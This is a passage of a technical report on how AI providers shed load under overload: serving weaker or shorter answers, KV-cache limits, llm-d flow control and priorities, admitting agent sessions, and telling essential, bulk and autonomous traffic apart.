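### Smaller and compressed models

A provider can save work by using a smaller model, which needs less computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) shows how this can increase the total work when dissatisfied users ask again. In its example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per answer and a weak one takes 60. The weak model fails 60% of users, and 80% of those ask again, so 48% of its answers lead to another request. Each task then needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.48), or about 1.92, attempts and takes 115 milliseconds.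 The weak model uses 42% less electricity per task than the strong one but 15% more capacity.

Suppose the provider can complete 30,000 strong answers a second and receives 33,300 requests, so its backlog grows by 3,300 a second. Moving everyone to the weak model raises output to 50,000 answers a second, but 24,000 of those users send another request, and the backlog grows by 7,300 a second. Sanabria instead proposes moving only the 30% of traffic that the weak model handles well, before the surge begins. That would keep the servers at 98% of capacity.

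The provider may also get stuck on the weak model. Suppose traffic falls back to 20,000 new requests a second. The strong model would have about 2,000 requests in progress, but the weak one has about 2,300 because users repeat questions. A rule that restores the strong model when requests in progress drop below 2,100 would never switch back at this load. This is another metastable failure, sustained by repeated questions instead of automatic retries.

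Sanabria chose these failure rates for illustration, and 60% is high. With the same processing times, the weak model saves capacity if fewer than 40% of its answers lead to another request.

He proposes degrading service first for the customers who would be harmed least per unit of capacity freed. Someone who copies fields into a table would get the weak model before a researcher does. But he measures harm in money, including the future business lost when customers leave. A small clinic might therefore rank below a large advertising firm, whereas it would rank above the firm if requests were ordered by criticality label.

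A provider can also keep the same model but compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. *MorphServe* (2025) found that permanent compression lowered output quality by 2.34 to 9.47%. Its own system, which swaps in compressed layers only under heavy load, largely preserved quality.

A provider that switches to a different model can easily disclose the change by naming that model in the response. A model with compressed layers usually keeps its name, so users would need a separate notice about the compression.

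### Shorter answers, less reasoning and older copies

Shorter answers save work because the model generates fewer tokens. *BeLLMan* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of research papers, using a mid-sized model on eight graphics processors. When the model began to slow down, a controller predicted how long each summary would be and told the model to write 5 to 20% fewer words. During the congested period, the system completed 19% more requests and used about 25% less energy. Another model compared the summaries with ones written without a limit, and the median similarity was 87% while the controller was cutting length and 88% while it wasn't.

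The median cut was only 8%, which on its own would raise capacity by about 9%, so the 19% gain may depend partly on the test, in which peak traffic lasted about 90 seconds. The system doesn't tell users about the cuts, and the researchers kept them smaller than the normal variation in length so that users might not notice. They advise against shortening code, and Anthropic's experience with its coding tool, Claude Code, supports that advice. On 16 April 2026, the company limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. LeadDev reports that coding quality fell measurably and that Anthropic reversed the change four days later. A personal blog, ice-ice-bear (2026), reports a 3% drop on the company's evaluations.

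Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes computation too. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, halving the reasoning removes 40% of its output. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning made the program seem frozen. The blog describes this as a silent change, and Anthropic later called it the wrong choice. Users complained about quality for six weeks, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three overlapping changes, so the complaints don't show how much harm the lower effort did.

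Another change shortened the context, the earlier text that the model reads before it answers. A shorter context saves processing and accelerator memory. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive. Users also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so the bug may have added work instead of saving it. Clearing the reasoning only once, as Anthropic intended, would presumably have done much less harm.

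Reusing a stored answer saves nearly all the work of running the model, but only if someone has asked the same question before and the answer doesn't depend on who asks. It suits questions about opening hours better than questions about a patient's records. Bing keeps stored results for longer under heavy load. In its second degraded state, which combines several such measures, very recent content appeared about 15% less often on desktop computers. A service can show users when a stored answer was written.

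### Halving the length of 60% of answers

Suppose an AI service can complete 100 requests a second and receives 120. It halves the average output length for 60% of them. Assume that:

- generating output takes 80% of the work, and reading prompts takes the rest;
- the work of generating output is proportional to its length;
- the shortened answers would otherwise have had average length;
- nobody asks again because an answer was too short.

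The saving is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24% of all work. The service can now complete 100/0.76, or about 132 requests a second. It can answer all 120 with 9% of its capacity left.

The result is sensitive to the last two assumptions. If the shortened answers would have made up only 30% of all output, the saving is 12%, and the service can complete about 114 requests a second and is still overloaded. Each person who receives a short answer and then asks for a full one adds a whole request. If more than about one in eight do this, the service becomes overloaded again, and if two in five do, there is no saving left.

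### Weaker answers without a warning

Serving a weaker model's answer without telling the caller can be worse than returning an error, because a caller who gets an error knows to find another way. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, and 1,000 of them contain a dangerous combination of drugs. The strong model misses 1% of these, the weak model 5%, and a pharmacist checking by hand 2%. The hospital misses 50 if the provider silently switches to the weak model, but 20 if the provider returns errors and pharmacists take over. Similarly, an engineer may release unsafe code because a weaker model overlooked a security flaw.

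If no pharmacist is free, however, returning an error leaves all 1,000 undetected, so the weak model is much better than nothing. If the hospital is told that the weak model is in use, it can decide whether to have pharmacists recheck the prescriptions that the model passed. Together, the two checks would miss only one combination in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but in practice both may well miss the same difficult cases.

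Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, though it was trying to prevent misuse, not save capacity. For some requests about cybersecurity and biology, the service visibly switched to an older model, Opus 4.8. In a passage quoted by Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic argued that this was far better for users than a refusal. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But for requests about building frontier language models, the company planned to make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

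After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said these requests would also visibly switch to Opus 4.8. It had defended the hidden version as a way to avoid helping people who break its terms. Secrecy may make such a rule harder to evade, but a provider that is merely short of capacity doesn't have that reason to hide what it is doing.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often providers weaken answers under load. Sanabria writes that congested providers do this instead of turning customers away, while Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower effort setting in Claude Code doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's statement, since the model was unchanged, but the distinction would matter little to a user who received worse code.

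Callers could also state in advance, in a field of the request, whether they would rather have a weaker answer or an error. A hospital could test the weaker model on its own cases before deciding. Callers would have less reason to abuse this field than a criticality label, because those who insist on a full answer would be refused more often during an overload. The response would also need a machine-readable field marking weaker answers. Otherwise, an agent on the third of fifty steps might base the remaining steps on a weaker answer without detecting it.

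### Removing tools

Tools are functions that a model can ask a program to run, for example to search the web, edit a file or send an email. After each tool call, the model usually runs again to read the result, so an agent that makes 20 tool calls one after another needs 21 runs. Without tools, the agent gets one answer from a single run, which saves the other 20 if it then stops.

Bing's Copilot Search, which answers questions in conversation, cuts its extra model calls in a similar way. Under load, it first moves its tab to the right on the page, then switches off additional suggestions and some other features, and hides the tab only as a last resort.

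Removing tools limits what an agent can do but leaves ordinary question answering intact. A doctor can still get a summary of a record she pastes in, but the model can't look up this morning's drug recalls. The user should be told this, because an answer based only on training data may be out of date. An agent booking deliveries can still describe the next booking but can't make it. Removing tools could therefore be useful under an emergency order directed at autonomous software.

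Developers can get around the restriction because they run many tools on their own machines. The model only writes a request, and the developer's program carries it out. Even if a provider rejects prompts that use its official tool format, a developer can describe the same tools in plain text and have a program search the model's answer for commands.

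## Load shedding in AI inference servers

The methods described so far mostly count requests or measure how long they wait. Both are harder to use on a server that runs a language model, because one request can take up as much of the machine as a thousand others, and the server often can't predict which requests will be that large.

### Reading, generating and the KV cache

A language model server handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The server keeps intermediate results for each token in the KV cache to avoid reprocessing the text at every step. A request's share of this memory grows with every token it generates, and the server can reuse that memory only after the request ends.

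Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 33 billion parameters, can run on two of NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors. To generate one token, the processors have to read all the parameters, about 66 gigabytes, from memory, which takes about 10 milliseconds. One read can generate a token for each of many requests, so the server runs requests together in a batch and adds a new one whenever another finishes. A batch of fifty can produce nearly fifty times as many tokens a second as a single request, but memory and computing power limit the gain from larger batches.

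Inference servers process requests in batches, so processor utilization is a poor sign of whether a server is saturated. A graphics processor at 100% might be working on one huge prompt or efficiently serving a hundred small ones, as the *Flow Control Layer User Guide* points out. The guide covers the Gateway API Inference Extension, an add-on to Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines).

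Memory is often the tighter limit. For each token, Qwen3-32B stores a key and a value in each of its 64 layers. Each consists of 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

The two processors have 160 gigabytes of memory in total. After the parameters and some working space, about 70 gigabytes remain for the cache, enough for about 270,000 tokens. The table compares two requests, assuming each receives 40 tokens a second.

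| | Short question | Long document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 200 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| Output | 100 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Cache used at the end | 0.08 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Time spent generating | 2.5 s | 50 s |
| Average tokens held × seconds | 625 | 1,550,000 |

The long request needs about a hundred times as much memory and holds it twenty times as long, so it uses about 2,500 times as much of the cache over time. The server has room for 900 of the short requests at once, but only eight of the long ones. A limit of 50 requests in progress would leave most of the cache empty if the requests were short and fail to protect the server if they were long.

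The server can count the tokens in a prompt when it arrives, but the output length isn't known yet. A 200-token question might produce a one-word answer or 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which would hold memory for more than eight minutes at the same speed. Callers can set a maximum length, but many set it far above what they need. If the server reserved memory for 20,000 output tokens per request, it could run only 13 at once, and most of the reserved space would stay empty. Servers therefore usually admit requests according to the memory in use now, and sometimes run out of memory later.

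Load shedders can also underestimate load if they don't count generated tokens. NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, can refuse new requests when every suitable server has filled more than a set share of its cache, such as 85%. NVIDIA's *Request Rejection* advises operators to turn on tracking of generated tokens when outputs are long. Without it, those tokens can fill the cache while the router's recorded load stays below the threshold.

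Customer quotas that count requests have the same problem. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, proposes giving each customer explicit rights to tokens per second, cache memory and requests in progress. A customer entitled to a fifth of the cache in the example could run 180 of the short requests at once, or one of the long ones.

### Critical and sheddable requests

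The Gateway API Inference Extension, introduced in 2025, adds a component that chooses a server for each request from current measurements, such as queue length and memory use. Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* reports that, in a test with ten copies of the model Llama 2, the extension had about the same throughput as ordinary load balancing. Above 500 requests a second, the slowest tenth of requests finished sooner with the extension.

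CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes two main labels for overload in the first version, Critical and Sheddable. A sheddable request could go only to a server with less than 80% of its cache in use and fewer than five requests waiting. If no server qualified, the component dropped the request at once. A critical request always went to a server, even if every queue was long.

This rule had two weaknesses. A one-second burst was enough to make the component refuse background work that could have waited. And once critical requests were in a server's queue, the component could no longer reorder them or move them to another server. A server that takes requests in order of arrival might make an urgent question wait behind a large batch job, even if the question is labelled critical.

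### llm-d flow control

llm-d is open-source software that distributes requests across many model servers. Its flow control holds requests in a central queue instead of sending them on to servers that are already full. The project introduced this feature as an experiment and declared it ready for production in llm-d version 0.8. Red Hat made it generally available in a commercial product, Red Hat AI Inference 3.5, in August 2026. In another of its products, OpenShift AI, the company offers flow control only as a preview and advises against using it in production.

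A request passes through the following steps, which combine Red Hat's description with llm-d's *Flow Control*:

1. The operator's gateway attaches two headers. `x-llm-d-inference-objective` names the kind of work, such as "premium-traffic", and `x-llm-d-inference-fairness-id` names the tenant, meaning the customer or team that sent the request.
2. A program called the Endpoint Picker looks up the priority of that kind of work. Priorities are whole numbers, and higher numbers go first. A request without an objective gets priority 0.
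3. The picker puts the request in a queue for that priority and tenant. All the queues with the same priority form a priority band.
4. The picker starts with the highest band that has requests waiting and compares the saturation signal with that band's dispatch ceiling. If the signal has reached the ceiling, this band and all lower bands wait.
5. If the band may proceed, the picker chooses one of its tenants and then a request from that tenant's queue, usually the oldest.
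6. Only then does it choose a server, preferring one that has room and may already hold part of the prompt in its cache.

Flow control waits until the last step to choose a server, so a request can go to whichever one becomes free first. In a surge, servers without flow control accept every request, and answers start quickly but then appear slowly because too many requests share the processors. Flow control makes users wait longer for the first word, but the text then arrives at a steady pace.

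The standard saturation signal combines queue length and cache use. For each server, the picker divides both by their thresholds, which are 5 waiting requests and 80% of the cache by default, and takes the larger result as the server's score. The signal is the average score across all servers, and the pool counts as full when it reaches 1. For example, a server with 3 requests waiting and 72% of its cache in use has results of 0.6 and 0.9, so it scores 0.9. A second server with one request waiting and 40% of its cache in use scores 0.5. The signal for the pair is 0.7.

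The average load can hide an overloaded server. If one server is at 1.5 and another is at 0.3, the average is 0.9, so the picker keeps sending requests. A separate check of each server's own load keeps new requests away from the overloaded one. The average can also overstate the pool's load, because it counts a small server as much as a large one. A small, full server can therefore delay requests to the whole pool.

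The measurements also arrive with a delay, during which the picker may send many requests to servers that have just filled up. llm-d's *[Experimental] Flow Control* therefore recommends that production systems count requests in progress instead. That count is immediate but doesn't reflect memory use. The guide's limit of 132 requests suits its own test traffic for Qwen3-32B on 16 H100s, arranged in eight pairs. In the example above, 132 requests fit in one pair's cache if they hold about 2,000 tokens each. If all 132 were long documents, they would need almost 16 times the available memory.

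### Dispatch ceilings and fairness

By default, every band has the same ceiling, 1. Priority then decides which request goes next but doesn't reserve any capacity. Suppose eight long batch jobs fill a pool while no urgent work is waiting. An urgent request that arrives next goes to the front of the queue but still has to wait for a job to finish. If each job takes 50 seconds and the jobs started at even intervals, the wait averages about three seconds and can reach six.

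An operator can avoid this wait by giving the batch band a lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.75, batch work stops entering the pool when six of the eight places are in use, so two urgent requests can start immediately. However, these two places stay empty when there is only batch work to do. Once urgent requests fill the remaining places, any further ones still have to wait.

Priority between bands is strict. While the top band has requests waiting, no request from a lower band can start. This protects urgent work, but if the top band never empties, the lower bands get no service. Label inflation, in which too many requests are marked urgent, tends to cause this.

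Within a band, llm-d by default takes the oldest request first, regardless of tenant. If one tenant sends 900 requests and two others then send ten each, the two smaller tenants wait behind all 900. Under the alternative policy, round robin, the tenants take turns, so all of the smaller tenants' requests reach the servers after about 30 turns. Round robin does not account for the number of tokens in each request, so a tenant that sends only long documents would still use far more of the servers' capacity than one that sends short questions.

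Priority has a weaker role in NVIDIA's Dynamo, which can use it to order waiting requests, guide the model server and decide what stays in the cache. But according to NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling*, priority reserves no capacity, and a new request may enter directly while more important ones are waiting. Dynamo's rejection thresholds are based only on the servers' load, so priority doesn't determine which new requests it refuses when all servers are full.

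### Negative priorities, queue limits and expiry

A priority below 0 marks a request as sheddable. Without flow control, llm-d still uses the older method. When the pool is full, it immediately refuses sheddable requests and sends all others to the servers. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes the same rule for Google's managed gateway, which drops sheddable requests first and returns error 429.

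With flow control, sheddable requests join a queue like all others. The picker refuses a request only if its band's queue or the total queue is full, or if the request has waited too long. Operators can shed more background work by giving its band a shorter queue. llm-d's example configuration allows 500 waiting requests at priority 100, 200 at priority 0 and 50 at priority −10. It also allows 15 requests in progress per server. If 150 requests at priority −10 reached a single idle server at the same moment, about 15 would start, 50 would wait and 85 would get error 429.

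Separate limits for each band prevent a flood of batch requests from filling the space that urgent ones need. Since version 0.9, llm-d has by default limited each band to 5,000 waiting requests and each wait to 60 seconds. If 5,000 requests were waiting, a pool that completes ten a second would clear about 600 before the other 4,400 expired. The servers do no work on expired requests, which avoids the collapse described in the first section, but thousands of callers would wait a minute for an error that the picker could have sent at once. An operator of such a pool would do better to set a limit of a few hundred.

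The 60-second limit also works badly for batch jobs, because a job that could have waited all night gets an error after a minute and has to be retried. llm-d offers a separate program, described in its *Asynchronous Processing*, that keeps such jobs in a message queue and releases them only when the servers have spare capacity.

llm-d returns error 503 when a request expires in the queue and 429 when the queue is full. As the section on clients explained, AWS's libraries retry much sooner after an unexplained 503 than after a 429. A client that followed the same rules would therefore retry almost immediately after its request had spent a minute in the queue and expired. llm-d now adds a header with the reason for each refusal, which a better client could use to decide how long to wait before retrying.

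If the picker crashes, llm-d's standard setup sends requests straight to the model servers, without queues or priorities. This keeps the service available during an ordinary fault, but it would be the wrong setting for an operator who relied on the picker to block a class of traffic. Kubernetes also offers a setting that makes requests fail until the picker returns.

### Red Hat's benchmark

Red Hat tested flow control with gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on H100 processors. Requests came in four bands, called Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze Batch. When the pool was full, requests in the top three bands typically received their first token in under one second, while Bronze Batch requests waited far longer.

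Other tests had several tenants. In one, two real-time tenants shared a server with a lower-priority tenant whose traffic surged, and most of the backlog formed in the lower-priority tenant's queue. In a test of round robin, one tenant sent a much larger burst than two others in the same band, and its requests slowed down much more than theirs.

These results confirm that the labels work as intended when the operator has tuned the system, but they are weaker evidence about the delays to expect elsewhere. A small model finishes most requests quickly, so places become free often, but an urgent request could wait much longer behind jobs that generate for minutes. Red Hat advises operators to repeat the test with their own model and traffic, including large batch requests. It also found that delays during a surge depended on whether the system counted requests or measured queues.

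### Stopping a request that is already running

Admission control can't free memory held by requests that are already running, but vLLM, the model server that llm-d most often uses, can. When its cache fills up, vLLM preempts a running request by interrupting it, deleting its cached results and returning it to the queue. It preempts the most recent request under its usual first-come, first-served policy, and the least important one in priority mode. When memory is available again, vLLM recomputes the deleted results and continues from the last token.

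A server can redo the work lost to preemption in less time than it first took. Suppose vLLM interrupts the long request from the table after 1,000 output tokens, which took 25 seconds to generate. It can process the prompt and those 1,000 tokens in parallel, so recomputing the cache takes about three seconds if the processors run at half their peak speed. But if memory stays short, the server may interrupt the same request several times, and each interruption adds about three seconds of work that produces no new text.

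Ending a request outright wastes more work. llm-d's optional in-flight eviction feature ends running requests with negative priority when more important ones are waiting. The caller gets an error and loses all 25 seconds of generation, unless it kept the partial text and can ask the model to continue from it.

When llm-d has to stop a request, it picks the most recently started one among those with the lowest priority. If eight 50-second requests started at even intervals, the newest has been running for about three seconds on average and a randomly chosen one for 25, so stopping the newest wastes about an eighth as much work as stopping one at random.

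Eviction also takes time to free memory, because the model server must first detect the cancellation and stop generating. llm-d's developers advise operators to check this on their own servers before enabling the feature. They recommend eviction only for work that the caller can safely repeat, such as batch jobs.

### Mooncake's early rejection

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, so that a long prompt doesn't slow down the text other users are receiving. With this separation, a request may finish prefill when the decode machines have no room for it, which wastes the work of processing the prompt.

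Qin, Li and colleagues encountered this problem with Mooncake, the system that serves Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi. Their 2024 technical report, which preceded their paper at the storage conference FAST in 2025, describes a remedy called early rejection. Before prefill begins, Mooncake checks the load on both groups of machines and refuses the request if either is too full.

This first version made the load swing. When the decode machines were full, Mooncake refused new requests, and the prefill machines emptied. By the time the decode machines had room, little new work was on its way to them, so they emptied too. Mooncake then accepted many requests at once, which all reached the decode machines later and filled them again. The cause is the delay between accepting or refusing requests and the effect on the decode machines' load, as with the late signals described in the section on admission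 control.

Qin and colleagues therefore predicted how full the decode machines would be when the new request finished prefill. Predicting each request's output length was too difficult, so they assumed every request spends the same time in decode. That was enough to estimate how many requests would have finished by then.

In a test that replayed about 23,000 recorded requests at twice the original speed on eight prefill and eight decode machines, Mooncake refused 4,183 requests when it checked each group separately, 3,771 with early rejection and 3,589 with the prediction. The prediction reduced refusals by 14% compared with checking each group separately, but completed requests rose by only about 3% because most requests succeeded under all three methods. The gain should be larger where prompts are long, since each late refusal then wastes more work.

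### Research on mixing urgent and patient work

A long prompt can also delay urgent requests during prefill. Reading the 30,000-token document in the example takes about three seconds, and if the server reads it without stopping, every new question has to wait. Many servers instead divide prompts into chunks and can switch to another request between them. Smaller chunks shorten the wait but use the processors less efficiently. Other systems can switch after each layer of the model, which adds overhead for every layer. *FlowPrefill* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by letting a server interrupt a prompt at points that don't depend on the size of the pieces it schedules.

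*Niyama* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) runs requests with different deadlines on the same machines. Its scheduler changes the chunk size according to how much time the waiting requests have left. When it can't meet every deadline, it postpones some requests so that the others finish on time. Niyama served 32% more load than separate groups of machines for each kind of request. Under extreme load, it missed about a tenth as many deadlines as existing schedulers.

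*HyGen* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) fills gaps in interactive traffic with offline work. It predicts how long each batch will take and adds offline requests only if the interactive ones will still meet their latency targets. Total throughput was up to 3.87 times that of a server running only interactive requests, but much of this gain came from using otherwise idle capacity. A more informative comparison is with other systems that mix both kinds of work, and HyGen completed up to 5.84 times as much offline work as they did.

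Both studies support running urgent and delay-tolerant work on the same machines, because the delay-tolerant work can yield to urgent work within a fraction of a second. Sharing also makes the service more dependent on correct labels, because with separate machines a mislabelled batch job can slow down only the group of machines it was sent to.

### Why agents are awkward to shed

An agent's task may need dozens of model calls, and it usually has no value until the last one is complete. Suppose a task needs 20 calls, the service admits each with probability 0.9, and the agent gives up after a refusal. The chance of finishing is

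0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so only 12% of tasks succeed, although the service accepts nine calls in ten. This is the same waste as in WeChat's tasks, with more calls per task. On average, the service completes 7.9 calls for each task that starts, enough to finish about 40% of the tasks if it spent them on whole ones.

With three attempts per call, 98% of these tasks would finish. Retries help much less in a severe overload, as the 50-call example in the section on clients showed.

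Each call also tends to be larger than the last, because the agent sends the whole history again. Suppose the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500. The twentieth prompt then has 33,500 tokens, and the 20 prompts together have 385,000. If the server still has the earlier text in its cache, it has to process only 33,500 new tokens over the whole task and can reuse the other 91% of the total. llm-d's developers report a similar rate in their production agent workloads, which reuse 92% of prompt tokens.

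Making an agent wait between calls can therefore create extra work. If the server has discarded the agent's cached text by the time it returns, the server has to read up to 33,500 tokens instead of 1,500. Refusing the first call of a new task wastes almost no work. Stopping a task halfway can also cause problems outside the AI service, for example if an agent has cancelled a delivery but not yet ordered its replacement.

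For these reasons, a service should refuse whole sessions, much as DAGOR refuses all of a user's requests. It would admit or refuse each session at its first call, record the decision, and give later calls from admitted sessions priority over calls from new sessions. This requires a session identifier, which some systems already have. In NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing*, one identifier can cover an agent and the subagents it starts, although NVIDIA uses it for tracing rather than admission.

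Admitting a session commits the service to calls it hasn't yet received. Suppose a server can run 132 calls at once, and each agent has a call running for 5 seconds out of every 30 because its tools run the rest of the time. With 792 agents, the average demand would be 132 calls at once, but demand would exceed that about half the time. With 650 agents, the average would be 108, and demand would exceed 132 less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the agents act independently, which they don't if they all start at midnight.

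The service also needs a limit on the length of a session. Otherwise, a developer could keep one session open for weeks without going through admission control again. A limit on tokens would be better than one on calls, since later calls are much larger. When a session reaches the limit, the service could allow the agent a few more calls to save its work.

Some schedulers for agents do nearly the opposite. *Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats all the calls of a task as one program and favours programs that have used the least processing time so far. It completed 4 to 15 times as many programs as vLLM at the same latency, because short tasks no longer waited behind long ones. This works well when every task eventually gets its turn. But if the service has to refuse some calls, the rule would cut off the tasks that have already used the most processing time, wasting the work done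 on them.

### How AI companies have restricted use to save capacity

AI companies have limited one kind of use several times to keep the rest of a service running. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was short of servers after a sudden rise in popularity, so it stopped selling new credit for its developer interface for almost three weeks. Customers could still spend the credit they had. This protected existing users from new demand, regardless of what anyone used the model for.

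OpenAI limited image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, when a new image generator attracted far more use than the company had expected. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI's graphics processors were "melting" and announced temporary rate limits. OpenAI also delayed the feature for free users, while text conversations continued. Image generation is easy to limit separately because the service can recognise a request for an image.

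Anthropic's restrictions have come closest to limiting autonomous software. In July 2025, the company announced weekly limits for subscribers, effective 28 August, citing among its reasons that some people ran Claude Code continuously in the background. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. They applied to any heavy user, so a person working long hours could also reach them.

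In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during the busiest hours of the working day. Staff advised moving large background jobs to quieter times. On 4 April, the company stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that subscriptions weren't designed for the way these programs use the model and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API.

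That last measure singled out a class of mostly autonomous use, but people could keep running the same agents if they paid for each token. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour its own tools, so capacity may not have been the only motive. In all these cases, the companies restricted use by product, payment plan, function or time of day, which their billing and access systems could already recognise. None of the restrictions depended on how much harm refusing a particular request would do.

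## Telling essential, bulk and autonomous AI traffic apart

Billing systems record which product and plan a customer uses, but not what each request is for. To keep a hospital's requests running while stopping an advertising firm's, an AI provider has to recognise three kinds of traffic. Essential traffic is requests whose interruption would endanger life, safety or basic public services. Bulk traffic, such as batch document processing, can wait hours without much harm. Autonomous traffic comes from software agents that take many steps without a person approving each one.

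### Five kinds of evidence

The most reliable evidence is the class of service the customer bought, because the provider sold it and handles it separately. AI companies commonly offer a cheap batch service that may take hours, a standard service, and a faster priority service at a higher price. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* describes token prices splitting by speed, specialisation and economic value. A customer who sends a job to the batch service has accepted a delay, so the provider can be fairly sure the job can wait. But the choice doesn't show how much the job matters, since a casino might buy priority service for its chatbot while a public clinic uses the standard one.

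The account is the next best evidence. Each request carries a credential, usually a secret string called an API key, that ties it to a customer. The provider can confirm that a customer runs a hospital, and may have asked what the hospital uses the model for. But it can't tell from the account whether a particular request concerns a patient, because the emergency department, the billing office and the press team may all share that account.

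A provider also knows for certain which application sent a request if it made the application itself. Otherwise it often relies on what the developer declares. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many model providers, lets programs identify themselves in two optional headers. Willison used these to identify his own plug-in (*Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, 2025). The text of a request can also help, because agents built on the same software tend to open every session with the same instructions. Wang, Lin and colleagues found this in traffic from a coding product on Bailian, Alibaba's model platform (*SMetric*, 2026).

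The pattern of calls is weaker evidence. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11.7 million requests on a platform for AI agents with over 10,000 graphics processors. In automatic tool loops, the median time from the start of one request to the start of the next was 8 seconds, against 17 seconds for user messages. But a tenth of the automatic gaps were longer than 51 seconds, so a single gap is little evidence of whether a request was automatic. OpenRouter sorts keys into human, mixed and agentic using seven signals, including how often a key's requests call tools and how quickly one request follows another. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes this method and calls the result an estimate.

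Classifiers of this kind can mistake people who browse efficiently for software. When the internet company Akamai tested one on website visits, the people it wrongly flagged as agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave.

A provider also needs to know which requests belong together before it can see a pattern. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct sessions from recorded traffic afterwards. The number of earlier messages in a single request shows how far the session has gone, but a long human conversation has many too, so the count alone can't identify autonomous traffic.

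A request's content is the least reliable of the five, although it is the only one that directly concerns the request's purpose. Anthropic used its model Claude to score 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls.

| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
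| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

These scores measure the harm an action could do if it went wrong, but an operator cutting traffic needs to know what harm could follow if the action never happened. For example, a routine system check can hardly go wrong, but without it a hospital might not discover for hours that its patient monitors had lost their connection.

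Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. It couldn't determine whether a trade took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. When staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. A provider that relied on such a classifier would therefore miss some autonomous traffic.

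### Priority from the caller's identity

Of these five kinds of evidence, the account is the one that Red Hat's gateway uses to set priorities. As the previous section described, llm-d reads a request's priority from a header that names the kind of work. Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* explains how the gateway fills in this header after checking the caller's credential:

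| Caller | Value of the header |
| --- | --- |
| A program with its own service account | The account's namespace (the section of the computer system it belongs to) |
| A person with a user token | "authenticated" |
| Anyone without a credential | "unauthenticated" |

An administrator then creates an entry for each value and assigns it a priority. A hospital group could set "emergency-department" to 100 and "records-archive" to −10. If a program in the archive requests a summary, the gateway identifies its account, writes "records-archive" in the header and puts the request in the lower band, so the program cannot choose its own priority.

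In a different set-up for Amazon's cloud, Red Hat (2026) has the client choose the header's value. That is reasonable inside one organisation whose teams have agreed on the rules, but it lets any outside caller claim the top priority, and llm-d warns that this invites abuse. The project advises operators to remove these headers from external requests and have a trusted gateway write new ones based on the API key. A caller then needs the emergency department's credential to get its priority. Red Hat's *Enabling authentication and authorization for an LLM inference service* gives an example in which the credential expires after an hour, which limits the damage if someone steals it.

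The scheme can only separate requests as finely as the accounts do. Everyone with a user token gets the same value, so a surgeon and a receptionist have equal priority. A hospital that runs all its programs in one namespace gives them all the same priority. llm-d's default priority is 0, so anonymous callers would also rank above the records archive, which is at −10, unless the administrator creates an entry for "unauthenticated" with a lower priority.

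### Requests that arrive through another company

Many hospitals don't buy AI directly from the model's developer, and may instead use it through a cloud platform or as a feature of their medical records software. The software vendor may send all its customers' requests under a single API key. Suppose it sends 10,000 requests a minute, of which 500 come from emergency departments and the rest are for billing letters. The AI provider sees only one customer, so it can either stop all 10,000 requests or let them all through, even though 95% are for billing letters.

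When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the cloud company knows who holds the account, but the model's developer may not. Wang and colleagues note that intermediaries may hide the source of a request, and that a provider doesn't see an agent's internal logic. Anthropic notes that a person may later review the work of an agent that appears to act alone, outside the provider's view.

The company closest to the user therefore has to label each request and pass the label on. The records vendor could use separate keys for emergency departments and billing offices, which would take little work if it already keeps their data apart. But the provider then relies on the vendor's honesty as well as the hospital's. Netflix's rule that services may lower a request's priority but not raise it would help stop companies further along the chain from raising the priority, but it wouldn't prevent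 the vendor from setting it too high to begin with.

### How the three classes overlap

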